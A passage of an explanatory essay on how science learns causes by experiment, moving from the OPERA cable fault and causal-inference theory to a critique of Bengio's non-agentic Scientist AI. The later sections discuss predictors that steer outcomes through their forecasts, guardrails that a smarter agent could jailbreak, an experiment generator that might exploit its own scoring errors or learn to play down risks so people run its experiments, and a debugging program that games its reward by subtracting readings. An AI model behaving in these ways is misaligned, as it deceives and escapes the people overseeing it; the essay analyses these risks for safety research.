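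A protocol written in advance could easily have included the test that revealed the problem, because the physicists used a standard technique for measuring delays. An instruction to repeat the test every year would probably have exposed the fault in 2009. The cause was harder to foresee. A CERN spokesman quoted in *Hitches emerge as culprit in 'faster-than-light' particle* (2012) spoke of "a multitude of cables and equipment", and few people would have guessed that a poor connection could delay a signal instead of just weakening it. The investigation lasted until the middle of February, but the repair only required plugging a cable in properly.

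Much of the diagnosis needed no contact with the equipment. Particles called muons, produced by cosmic rays, sometimes travel almost horizontally through the mountain, crossing OPERA and then another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. Only about two a week cross both, but the detectors had been recording them for years. When the physicists compared the two sets of times, they found a sudden shift in about August 2008 and another in December 2011, when the cable was reconnected. The shift was about 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9. A program with only the stored data could have found this.

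The muons couldn't show which part had failed, so the physicists had to handle the connectors. When they plugged them in properly, the old delay came back, and when they deliberately screwed them in wrongly, they got an extra delay of about 74 nanoseconds. This was an experiment in von Wright's sense, with the instrument as the system to put in motion. The last step of the diagnosis couldn't be separated from the repair, because the physicists confirmed that they had found the fault by seeing whether the repair worked. Still, one person could have handled the connectors while another interpreted the delay.

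The cable was part of OPERA's own timing system, so the collaboration presumably needed nobody else's permission to fix it. But testing the result with new neutrinos required short pulses, which only CERN could provide. In the 2011 test, the beam was about 60 times weaker than usual, which left OPERA with far fewer neutrinos for its main work. CERN ran another short-pulse beam in May 2012.

This is typical of large experiments. In a review of Peter Galison's book *How Experiments End*, Hacking (1990) relates Galison's suggestion that a hand-made device on a desk was easy to modify whenever one changed one's mind about how it worked, but that huge investments in equipment largely fix in advance what kinds of data are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an example from Galison's history. One group had designed a detector to record an event only if it produced a muon.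 It would have ignored the events that later mattered most, called weak neutral currents, because they don't produce muons. Checking cables would not have helped, since nothing was broken. The group changed the design after others had impressed on them how important these events were in theory.

### Changing the surroundings: pigeons and a law

Some faults come from outside the apparatus. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, were trying to account for all the noise in a horn-shaped antenna. Radio engineers express noise as the temperature of an object that would give off the same amount. In their 1965 paper, they reported 6.7 degrees above absolute zero when the antenna pointed straight up. The atmosphere contributed 2.3 degrees, and the antenna itself and the ground together contributed about 0.9. The remaining 3.5 degrees were unexplained and did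 not vary with direction or season.

A pair of pigeons had been roosting in the horn and coated part of it with droppings, which might have been giving off radio noise. Wilson described in his 1978 Nobel lecture how they removed the birds, cleaned the antenna and put aluminium tape over its riveted joints. This reduced the noise only slightly. Physicists at nearby Princeton then explained the noise as radiation left over from the hot early universe.

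A maintenance list could have included cleaning the antenna and taping the joints, but probably not removing pigeons. No list of repairs could have included the right answer, that there was nothing to repair. A debugging program that had to choose from such a list would have kept making repairs. One rewarded for getting rid of the noise might have subtracted 3.5 degrees from every reading and missed one of the great discoveries of the century.

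As in the OPERA case, the attempted repair was also a test. Here its failure was useful because it ruled out the pigeons as the source of the noise. A remote expert could have listed the things to try if the people at the antenna had mentioned the birds, but would have had no reason to think of pigeons from the noise readings alone.

The astronomers were free to clean the antenna because their employer owned it, but that authority didn't quite extend to the pigeons. By later accounts, the pigeons were sent by company mail to another Bell site, flew back, and were eventually shot.

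Experimenters can't simply remove interference that comes from other people. Radio telescopes pick up signals so faint that an ordinary transmitter many kilometres away can drown them out. When American astronomers planned an observatory at Green Bank, West Virginia, they chose a valley where mountains block much of the radio noise, but they also needed the neighbours to limit theirs. In 1956 the state banned the operation of electrical equipment within ten miles of the telescopes if it interferes with them. Two years later, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses transmitters in the United States, created the National Radio Quiet Zone, which covers about 13,000 square miles. Anyone planning a new fixed transmitter in the zone has to notify the observatory, which can object.

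This correction came before most of the faults. The astronomers could predict that transmitters would be a problem, but nobody in the 1950s could have foreseen Wi-Fi routers. The state law covers them anyway because it prohibits interference from any device.

The Quiet Zone also separates diagnosis from repair. The observatory's staff can calculate how much a proposed transmitter would disturb them, and can drive around with a receiver looking for the source of a stray signal, but only the commission can refuse a licence. An experimenter free to use any means wouldn't need this arrangement, since cutting the power to the transmitter would be quicker. The arrangement exists because thousands of people live in the zone, and they bear the burden of making the telescopes work better.

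## How much can be learned without intervening?

Astronomers have learned a great deal about objects they can't touch, so a scientific machine might also be able to learn enough by observing. The LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that it couldn't. If two things tend to occur together, either might cause the other, something else might cause both, or the link might come from how somebody selected the cases. According to the post, no amount of data can show which explanation is correct without causal assumptions or actions.

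### Theories that fit the same records

Suppose a biologist records the activity of two yeast genes, A and B, in many cultures. Both genes are on in 40 percent of the cultures and both are off in another 40 percent. A alone is on in 10 percent, and B alone is on in the remaining 10 percent.

If gene A controls gene B, A is on half the time, and B matches it 80 percent of the time, then both are on in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of cultures, and only A is on in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent. The percentages are the same if B controls A in the same way. They are also the same if neither gene affects the other and each matches some unmeasured switch about 89 percent of the time.

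A million more cultures wouldn't help, because all three theories make the same prediction for each one. The expected information gain about which theory is true is zero. The theories differ only about what would happen if someone forced a gene on:

| Theory | B is on when someone forces A on | A is on when someone forces B on |
|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 80% | 50% |
| B controls A | 50% | 80% |
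| A hidden switch controls both | 50% | 50% |

If the biologist knows that one gene controls the other, forcing A on in a batch of cultures is enough to find out which gene is in control. If a hidden switch might instead control both, finding B on in 50 percent of those cultures doesn't settle whether B controls A or the switch controls both, so the biologist has to force B on as well.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

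Pearl calls the two kinds of question *seeing* and *doing*. Reading a barometer is seeing, and pushing its needle down by hand is doing. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which seeing and doing lead to opposite conclusions about a drug. The survival rate is more than 40 percentage points higher among patients who take the drug than among those who don't. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody took it. The drug goes mostly to patients with high blood pressure, whom it helps, but it harms many of the others.

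Pearl ranks *imagining* above seeing and doing. It covers questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the treated patients survive and so do half the untreated ones. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. The trial can't distinguish the two cases, so even experiments leave some causal questions open.

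Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. They describe a system by one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its causes and some background factors, and by probabilities for those factors. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every such system, there is another that has the same answers to every question about seeing but not to every question about doing. For almost every system, there is also another that matches it on every question about doing but not on every question about imagining. "Almost every" means that if someone drew a system at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero.

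Observation alone never determines what an intervention would do. If the variables in a system are related in any way, one can build a rival model that fits the same observations, in which a single hidden factor sets all the variables and none affects another. The hidden switch in the yeast example is a rival of this kind.

So the LessWrong poster is right about the mathematics, and Bengio had already accepted the point. He wrote in his 2023 blog post *AI Scientists* that many causal theories will fit any set of data, even an infinite one, unless it includes experiments on every possible cause. Nobody could run all of those experiments, since people can't move the sun. Bengio took this as a reason for caution and proposed that the AI keep every theory that fits, each with its probability, and consider them all when judging whether an action might do serious harm. That would prevent overconfidence,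 but the AI still wouldn't know which theory was true.

### How many experiments are enough?

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables. In each experiment, the investigator sets some variables at random and observes the rest. If one experiment can randomise any number of variables, then log₂ N + 1 experiments, rounded down to a whole number, are enough. In the worst case, when every variable is directly linked to every other, that many are also necessary.

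With eight variables, the investigator can randomise variables 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one experiment, 1, 2, 5 and 6 in a second, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 in a third. For any two variables, at least one of these experiments randomises one and leaves the other alone. If the other then varies with it, the randomised variable is the cause. Variable 1 is randomised in all three experiments, which hides whatever normally influences it, so the investigator also needs a fourth run in which they only observe.

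The same three researchers had shown in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2004) that N − 1 experiments are enough if each can randomise only one variable. In the worst case, choosing each experiment in the light of earlier results doesn't reduce this number. If the limit is k variables at a time, with k less than half of N, the number is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k.

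| Most variables that one experiment can randomise | Experiments for 64 variables | Experiments for 1,024 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 1,023 |
| 8 | 19 | 319 |
| Any number | 7 | 11 |

These figures depend on strong assumptions: no unmeasured factor influences two or more of the variables, the variables do not affect one another in a loop, and the way the investigator picks cases does not distort the results. The data must also show exactly which variables are related, as if the samples were infinite. Eberhardt and colleagues call their results the lowest of worst-case bounds and expect practical difficulties to matter a great deal. If there may be hidden common causes, they conjecture that N experiments are enough when each randomises a single variable, or 2 log₂ N when each can randomise many.

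Under these assumptions, the investigator can write down the whole plan for the eight variables before starting. So finding the causes among variables that people have already identified and can set requires only bounded steering. The plan does not help with a variable nobody has thought of, such as the gas in the *MET15* experiments. Such a plan may also be impossible to carry out, since randomly switching hundreds of genes on and off would probably kill a yeast cell.

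### Interventions that people have already made

The theorem applies to a system that has only observations, but a system that reads the scientific literature also has the results of experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that these are still the results of interventions, even for someone who only reads about them. Anyone who reads about Adam's yeast experiments learns what happened when somebody deleted a gene, just as the people in the laboratory did.

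Much of the literature also states causes outright. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), language models pick up causal relations from scientific text because people who understood those relations wrote it. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly suggested that an AI could assume people are usually right when they use causal language. The poster answered that such a system would only index existing knowledge and wouldn't be a scientist.

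A reader can use published results to make new predictions. If one laboratory has shown that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another that blocking the enzyme stops a parasite from growing, a reader can predict that the drug will stop the parasite from growing, even if neither laboratory tested this. But a reader is also limited by gaps in what people recorded. A machine that had read all the early papers on *MET15* would probably have made the same mistake as the biologists.

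### Natural experiments

Sometimes one thing changes while the rest stays the same, without any scientist arranging it. In September 2013, Wales began to offer older people a vaccine against shingles, a painful rash caused by the chickenpox virus. People born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for at least a year, and those born earlier were never eligible. Only 0.01 percent of people born a week too early got the vaccine, compared with 47.2 percent of those born a week later. People born a week apart should be much alike in other respects, so the rule assigned eligibility almost at random.

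Eyting, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*, compared people born close to either side of that date. They estimated that the vaccine cut the chance of a new dementia diagnosis over seven years by 3.5 percentage points. That is a reduction of about a fifth, with a wide range of uncertainty from about 7 to 33 percent. They also checked whether some other rule might have used the same date. They found no similar jump in dementia at 2 September in the neighbouring birth years, and generally no effect on other common diseases. Their method reproduced the effect on shingles that clinical trials had found. Xie, Eyting and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of herpes zoster vaccination at different stages*, report that the group also found fewer new dementia diagnoses in a natural experiment in Australia.

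A simple comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people is weaker evidence, even with more data. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Shingles vaccine linked to lower dementia risk among older adults*, describes an analysis of more than 500,000 people on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, in which those who had received a newer shingles vaccine had a 24 percent lower risk of dementia. The analysis adjusted for many differences between the groups, but O'Sullivan notes that it doesn't prove cause and effect. Eyting and colleagues explain that such studies are hard to trust because people who choose to be vaccinated may know more about health or be more motivated to look after themselves, and medical records seldom show this.

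A program with access to the Welsh records could have done the better analysis without contacting any patients. But the analysis would still have depended on officials who happened to choose a sharp cut-off and on people who gave the injections.

Geologists and astronomers rely heavily on changes they didn't cause. Geologists, for example, discovered that continents drift without intervening in the process. But both also use laboratory results. Geologists date rocks using rates of radioactive decay that physicists have measured, and astronomers identify the elements in a star by comparing its light with light from the same elements on Earth.

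### What assumptions can add

As Bareinboim and colleagues note, the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out causal inference from observations combined with assumptions. Some of the best-known results in their field show which assumptions are enough.

The LessWrong commenter proposed the most familiar one, that causes generally come before their effects. The poster agreed but thought it wouldn't solve much. In the yeast example, it rules out one of the three theories. If A always switches on ten minutes before B, then B doesn't control A, but a hidden switch might control both and act on A sooner, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

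Stronger assumptions can settle more. In the drug example, suppose that nothing relevant to survival affects who takes the drug except through blood pressure. One can then compare patients who have similar blood pressure and weight each group by its size:

P(survival | do(drug)) = Σ P(survival | drug, blood pressure) × P(blood pressure),

where the sum runs over the groups. The example's equations give these figures:

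| Patients | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 24% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76% | 2% | 31% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

The averages equal the results we would get by giving the drug to everyone or to no one, although nobody has done either. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) showed how to draw assumptions like this one as a diagram of arrows and use the diagram to check whether they are sufficient.

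The records can't confirm the assumption, however. Bareinboim and colleagues give another set of equations that produces exactly the same records, but in which the drug does nothing. To rely on the calculation, one needs some other reason to believe that blood pressure is the only link, such as knowing how the doctors decide.

Assumptions can also enter through the design of a learning program. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, that learned to predict the positions of planets accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

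Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got better results from simulated orbits. They gave the program continuous coordinates instead of sorting positions into thousands of bins, and they added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the program received. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler had. With only the most recent positions, it came to represent the gravitational force, as in Newton's theory. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on its current and previous positions, over a short enough interval.

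An ellipse shows only where an undisturbed planet will go, while a law of force also predicts the effect of an intervention, such as pushing the planet. The program found the law without any data on pushed planets. However, Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's answer when they chose how much history the program could use. Someone studying an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to use, and might need an experiment to find out.

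### Can a system learn to experiment by reading?

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a program that had only learned from records of experiments could run experiments itself. They simulated systems of five linked variables and recorded an expert program that changed each variable in turn, then used the results to raise a chosen variable. A second program learned to imitate these records. In all the recorded systems, variable D had no effect on variable E. The researchers then tested the imitator on systems in which E depended strongly on D. It found the link through its own tests and used it to achieve close to the best possible results.

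In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The imitator learned to test just those five, even for combinations it had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Given four examples, it could apply a strategy for experimenting to a feature that had never been the right answer in them, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

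The imitator still had to make changes to a new system to learn how it worked. The test worlds were also tiny, with few possible actions, and the researchers say that real causal structures can be much more complex. The study therefore shows that someone can passively learn a method of experimenting, but the facts about a new system may still have to come from new interventions.

Newer models are much better at such puzzles. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, 2026) gave people and language models four objects and a machine that lights up when the right ones are on it. The player had to find out which objects mattered and whether the machine needed any one of them or all of them together. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, solved all 24 games in which one object was enough and 22 of the 24 in which the machine needed two. People who chose their own tests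 solved 48 of 51 games of the first kind and 34 of 51 of the second. The weakest model, DeepSeek-chat, solved 11 of 24 and 1 of 24. Developers often train such models by letting them act as well as read, so the scores don't show how much of the models' ability came from reading.

The human results are more direct evidence about learning by watching. Some volunteers saw the same tests and results as another player. In the games that needed two objects, 45 percent of these watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69 percent of the players, although a perfect reasoner would have done equally well in either role. Other volunteers proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12 percent of them succeeded. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people benefit most from seeing the outcome of a test they chose themselves. A program might make fewer mistakes than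 these volunteers, as long as it had an accurate record of which tests people ran.

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) prove that, under certain simplifying assumptions about training, neither further training nor prompting enables a language model to distinguish causal structures whose descriptions are almost identical. They instead ask the model about interventions that nobody carries out, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another, and a separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each structure. On their larger test problems, this method did better than further training.

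The method can bring out information that is already in the description or in the model's background knowledge, but it can't replace a real intervention. The guarantee that it finds the right structure assumes that the model answers correctly more than half the time. If someone described the two yeast genes to the model and asked what would happen to B if A were on, its answer would be a guess unless its background knowledge included something about those genes.

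### Which questions need a new experiment?

Existing data can answer some questions about untested cases. AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins that nobody has examined because researchers had already measured a great many others. Such predictions work best when the new case resembles the old ones and the same causes apply.

Someone has to intervene when the remaining theories all fit the existing data but predict different results from a change that neither people nor nature has made. In the *MET15* case, a program that had considered the gas could have suggested removing it, but it couldn't have learned from the old growth tests whether the yeast would then grow.

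The shingles vaccine raises both kinds of question. The Welsh records are good evidence about its effect on people who were close to 80 when the programme began, but they can't settle whether vaccinating people at 50 would prevent dementia 30 years later. Someone has to vaccinate people at 50 and wait to find out, unless a health service has already done so under a rule with a similarly sharp cut-off. Either way, nurses give the vaccine, and a computer program can analyse the results without intervening itself.

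## How do proposals for a non-agentic scientist separate inference from action?

Since 2023, Bengio has been working on a design in which a computer program does the analysis and people or separate software take the actions. He and LawZero now call it the Scientist AI. Its versions differ in how involved the program is in experiments.

### From pure theory to proposed experiments and back

In his 2023 blog post, Bengio modelled the system on "ideal non-experimental scientists", like a pure physicist who reads everything, including reports of other people's experiments, but never runs one. One neural network, the AI Scientist, would generate theories, favouring those that are simple and explain the data well. A second, the AI Agent, would learn from the first to answer questions. Bengio called it an agent because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then follow its answer. He thought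 the AI Scientist was the safest kind of AI, since it has no goal and doesn't plan. He also suggested banning powerful AI systems that act in the world on their own, including "experimentalists", unless somebody proves them safe.

Even then, Bengio allowed people to ask the system for suggested experiments, provided that they decide what to do with the suggestions and the system doesn't have the pursuit of knowledge as an explicit goal. *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* reproduces the passage.

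By February 2025, proposing experiments had become one of the main proposed uses of a non-agentic scientist. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe research as a cycle in which data suggest theories, theories suggest experiments, and experiments produce new data. The Scientist AI would generate the theories and propose the experiments, which people would perform or simulate. Bengio and colleagues argue that science would then not need agents trained by reinforcement learning.

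In LawZero's 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues describe a more passive system, the Scientist AI, which neither performs experiments nor desires any understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit all the observations equally well, it averages over them and "rests in that ambiguity". They add that users have no way to give it a drive to settle the question.

The fullest technical account, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026), sets out the mathematics of the Predictor, the part that assigns probabilities. It includes no experiment generator and discusses running experiments only in an appendix, in reply to the objection that a competitive AI would have to run them. The most detailed design for choosing experiments is therefore still the one from 2025, which the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover.

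### How the 2025 design would propose an experiment

Nobody can list every possible experiment and calculate the expected information gain of each. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training one network to estimate how informative an experiment would be and another to write experiments. The estimator would learn from imagined experiments, in four steps:

1. The current generator proposes a candidate experiment, with some extra variety so that it explores.
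2. The Scientist AI draws a relevant theory at random, so that more probable theories come up more often.
3. It draws an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that someone has done the experiment.
4. It divides the probability that this theory gave to the outcome by the average probability over all the theories, and takes the logarithm.

Test A from the earlier example shows why this works. Its two theories, equally likely at the start, give a positive result probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Nine times in ten, the imagined outcome is the one that the chosen theory favours. The ratio is then 0.9/0.5, and its logarithm is 0.848 bits. Otherwise the ratio is 0.1/0.5, and the logarithm is −2.322 bits. The average is

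0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 ≈ 0.531 bits,

which is Test A's expected information gain. If a network learns to predict these logarithms from descriptions of experiments, with the usual squared-error penalty, its predictions approach the averages. It can then estimate the gain without anyone touching a test tube.

The generator would be a *GFlowNet*, or generative flow network, which builds an object piece by piece. It is trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score, whereas an ordinary optimiser looks for the highest-scoring one. If Tests A and B were the only candidates, with gains of 0.531 and 0.029 bits, a GFlowNet would propose Test A about 95 percent of the time. Some variety is useful because the estimator makes mistakes and researchers may want several experiments to choose from.

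Variety becomes a problem when there are many weak experiments. With a thousand tests as weak as Test B, the generator would propose Test A only about 2 percent of the time. The designers could correct this by raising every score to the fourth power, which would increase Test A's share to about 99 percent. Bengio and colleagues mention that such adjustments can make a GFlowNet close to an ordinary optimiser.

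The Scientist AI would then also serve as a guardrail that checks each proposed experiment. It would estimate the probability that the experiment violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and reject the experiment if that probability is too high. People would carry out the remaining experiments, and the results would go into the data for the next cycle.

The system's theories may be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues compare the training to a visually impaired person's search for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can guess where to look from the mountains already found, but can never be sure of having found them all. They suggest giving the system every theory that people have proposed, but that would not have helped much with *MET15*, because biologists had not thought of the gas.

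### Training without a stake in the outcome

The 2026 design starts with the data. People write to persuade, sell or entertain, and a network that learns to imitate their writing may also imitate their aims. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have a program label every record before training, a step they call *contextualisation*. A direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement counts as a factual observation. Almost everything else counts as a communication act, which records only that a particular source said something at a particular time.

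For example, the old claim that yeast without *MET15* needs organic sulfur would enter the data as "these biologists wrote this in this journal", which is true whatever the yeast does. Whether the yeast needs the sulfur is a separate, unobserved variable. Whenever the system explains why someone made a claim, it has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. A user can then ask about the yeast, not just about what biologists say.

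Experimental results don't always fit neatly into these categories. The OPERA clock gave direct measurements, but the conclusion drawn from them, that the neutrinos arrived 60 nanoseconds early, was false. If the program labelled that conclusion as a factual observation, the Predictor would have to treat it as certain and look for physics to explain it. Bengio and colleagues expect a few such errors and recommend quality checks and extra caution. They specify what contextualisation has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

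The Predictor then learns to approximate the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a fixed prior. Its training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. Training can include questions about what would happen if a laboratory ran a certain experiment, and can penalise wrong answers, but it can't favour a Predictor for giving answers that would lead the laboratory to run that experiment. The rule also forbids the common engineering practice of saving several versions of a network and keeping the one that does best after release.

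Bengio and colleagues make this precise with symmetries, and illustrate it with a number z that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The Predictor publishes a probability that the next move will be up. Publishing it influences the move, so that any prediction between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. A Predictor could therefore steer z toward 5 while staying accurate, by predicting 3/4 whenever z is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

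Up and down are mirror images in this example, and the prior favours neither. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to respect the symmetry:

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

At z = 0, this forces it to predict 1/2. The rule that steers toward 5 predicts 3/4 there, so it is not consequence-invariant. But a Predictor that always predicts that a move back toward 0 is likely passes the test, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry therefore rules out steering toward 5 but not toward 0. They don't analyse how much protection it would give in more realistic cases, which depends on how many such symmetries people can express in ordinary language.

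They apply the symmetry requirement to the training process rather than to every Predictor along the way, because a randomly initialised network would almost certainly violate it by accident. They also concede that the requirement is hard to check from a system's outward behaviour.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Forecasts about people can influence events in a similar way. Suppose a small company asks how likely it is to finish a drug trial. If the published forecast is 50 percent or more, its investors stay and the company has a 90 percent chance of finishing. If the forecast is lower, some investors leave and the chance is 20 percent. Forecasts of 90 and 20 percent would both be accurate, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy can still change the company's chance of finishing by choosing between them.

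In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the AI for its forecast on the assumption that nobody will see it, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. This assumption removes any reason to influence the reader. Critics correctly object that a predictor that ignores its own effects will make mistakes. If a clinical trial has a 60 percent chance of success when nobody publishes a forecast, the AI answers "60 percent". Investors who see that forecast may then keep funding the trial, which could raise its true chance to 90 percent.

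Fornasiere and colleagues accept that ignoring these effects risks systematic error, but point out that accounting for them could give the system a reason to influence the world. They propose specifying the forecast in the question. During training, people would only ask questions like "If you were to publish 60 percent, how likely would the trial be to finish?" The correct answer to that question is 90 percent. Every other possible forecast also has a single correct answer, so the Predictor no longer has anything to choose.

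Somebody still has to choose which forecast to publish, and in the 2026 design the *scaffold* does this. The scaffold is the ordinary code that surrounds the Predictor, puts questions to it and decides what to do with the answers. It looks for a forecast q that remains correct once people have seen it:

q = Q(trial finishes | do(publish q)).

If no such forecast exists, because every prediction of failure prompts a rescue and every prediction of success leads to complacency, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. If there are several, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits the least about the future. Here that would presumably be 20 percent, since it is nearer to even odds than 90, and publishing it would probably make the trial fail. The June 2026 paper also allows the scaffold to prefer the forecast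 with the lower predicted harm. This is steering, but it follows a rule that people wrote and can read. It seems the better option, because a rule that ignores the consequences affects the trial just as much.

The method works only if the Predictor answers these hypothetical questions correctly, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. People publish only one forecast in each case, so they never see what a different one would have done. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the data. Those would be experiments on the system's own influence, so a predictor that runs no experiments may still need someone else to run them.

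The problem doesn't arise in much of laboratory science, because a forecast can't change what a gene codes for, though it can affect which genes people decide to study.

### A theorem about dangerous predictors

Training might still arrive at a dangerous Predictor by chance. To study this, Bengio and colleagues have the designers specify a harmful event. A guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor expects to raise the risk of that event by more than a set amount. They call a Predictor dangerous if the answers that get through would together still raise the risk above an overall limit. They then prove that, at every step of training,

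probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised networks are sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

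The proof takes only a few lines, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring the dangerous networks. This is reasonable, although training could still favour them by coincidence. The argument for a small R is that a serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each error has a probability of 0.01 and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

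Bengio and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the tiny probability comes entirely from treating the errors as independent. If a single misunderstanding of what distress looks like could cause all 10,000 errors, and that misunderstanding had a probability of 0.01, the whole pattern would too. They argue that a systematic misunderstanding should clash with other things the Predictor has learned, and that training would penalise the clash. This argument is more convincing when the data contain evidence against the misunderstanding. The theorem also measures harm by the ideal probabilities given the data, so it doesn't count a hazard that the data don't reveal.

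The argument is even less reassuring about laboratory accidents. It concerns harms that require many errors or very large ones, whereas a modest underestimate of the risk of one dose could injure a patient.

Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor were perfect. It might not be, because small risks from many answers can add up. Suppose risk is measured, as they measure it, by the natural logarithm of the odds. If the guardrail lets each answer raise this figure by as much as 0.1, 50 answers in a row could raise it by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would then become about 1.5 percent, although the guardrail found every answer acceptable. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could work with a total risk budget, but leave the details to later work.

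### Putting the agency somewhere else

To answer the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments, Bengio and colleagues put agency in the scaffold, where people can inspect it, or leave it to people. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms of each action, and explicit safety criteria determine whether it goes ahead. If the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault and how likely it is to interrupt an essential service.

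The scaffold may also call on an untrusted agentic model, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the combined system may then be agentic. The separation protects the part that judges the actions. Whether the whole system is safe depends on how often that judgement is right and whether the scaffold can bypass it, and the theorem doesn't settle either question.

The proposals allow the system to use tools such as searches and simulations only to get closer to the ideal answer to the current question, and any component that learns to choose tools should be scored only on that. Running a simulation fits this rule, since the data may already imply an answer that the system hasn't had the computing time to work out. A laboratory experiment doesn't seem to fit, because it adds new data and so changes the ideal answer. An experiment generator scored on expected information about the world would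 therefore have to belong to the scaffold, with the other agentic parts.

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that his research programme would first build a guardrail and then an "agentic Scientist AI". The agent would choose actions using the Predictor's estimates of how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled critics' objection that the Predictor would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio replied that he more or less intended to make that conversion, and that the agent could keep the safety guarantees.

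He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent, but they disagree about whether the result can be safe. The claim that users have no channel for giving the Scientist AI a drive to experiment may be true of the Predictor alone. But if a user can ask how likely each outcome is under each theory, a short program can calculate which experiment would provide the most information and send it to a robot. The combined system would have a drive to experiment.

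### Does the experiment generator have a goal?

Fornasiere and colleagues define being goal-directed as preferring some outcomes to others. The 2025 generator favours Test A over Test B, and more strongly if the designers raise the scores to a power, though it has no preference between a positive and a negative result. So it has at least a narrow goal about which experiments to propose.

For safety, it matters more whether the generator has an incentive to get people to run its experiments. In the 2025 design it has none, because it trains on imagined outcomes, so a proposal gets the same score whether or not people run it. If the developers instead rewarded the generator for the uncertainty its experiments removed in the laboratory, a proposal that nobody ran would get no reward. Training would then favour anything that made people more likely to run one, such as playing down the risks.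 The generator could be the same kind of network in both cases.

The generator may also learn to exploit mistakes in its own score. Bengio described a similar danger to 80,000 Hours. If developers train an agent and a guardrail separately and the agent is much smarter, it can find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, as people do when they "jailbreak" a chatbot. Suppose that most candidate experiments are worth 0.03 bits, but the estimator wrongly gives one in 10,000 a score of 5 bits. If the generator proposed experiments in proportion to their scores, less than 2 percent of its proposals would be these wrongly scored experiments. If the designers raised the scores to the fourth power, nearly all of them would be.

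Bengio also proposes that the Predictor estimate how much confidence each of its probabilities deserves, so that the system can reject questions it can't answer reliably. This would help if those estimates remain accurate for experiments unlike anything in the data, where they are hardest to check.

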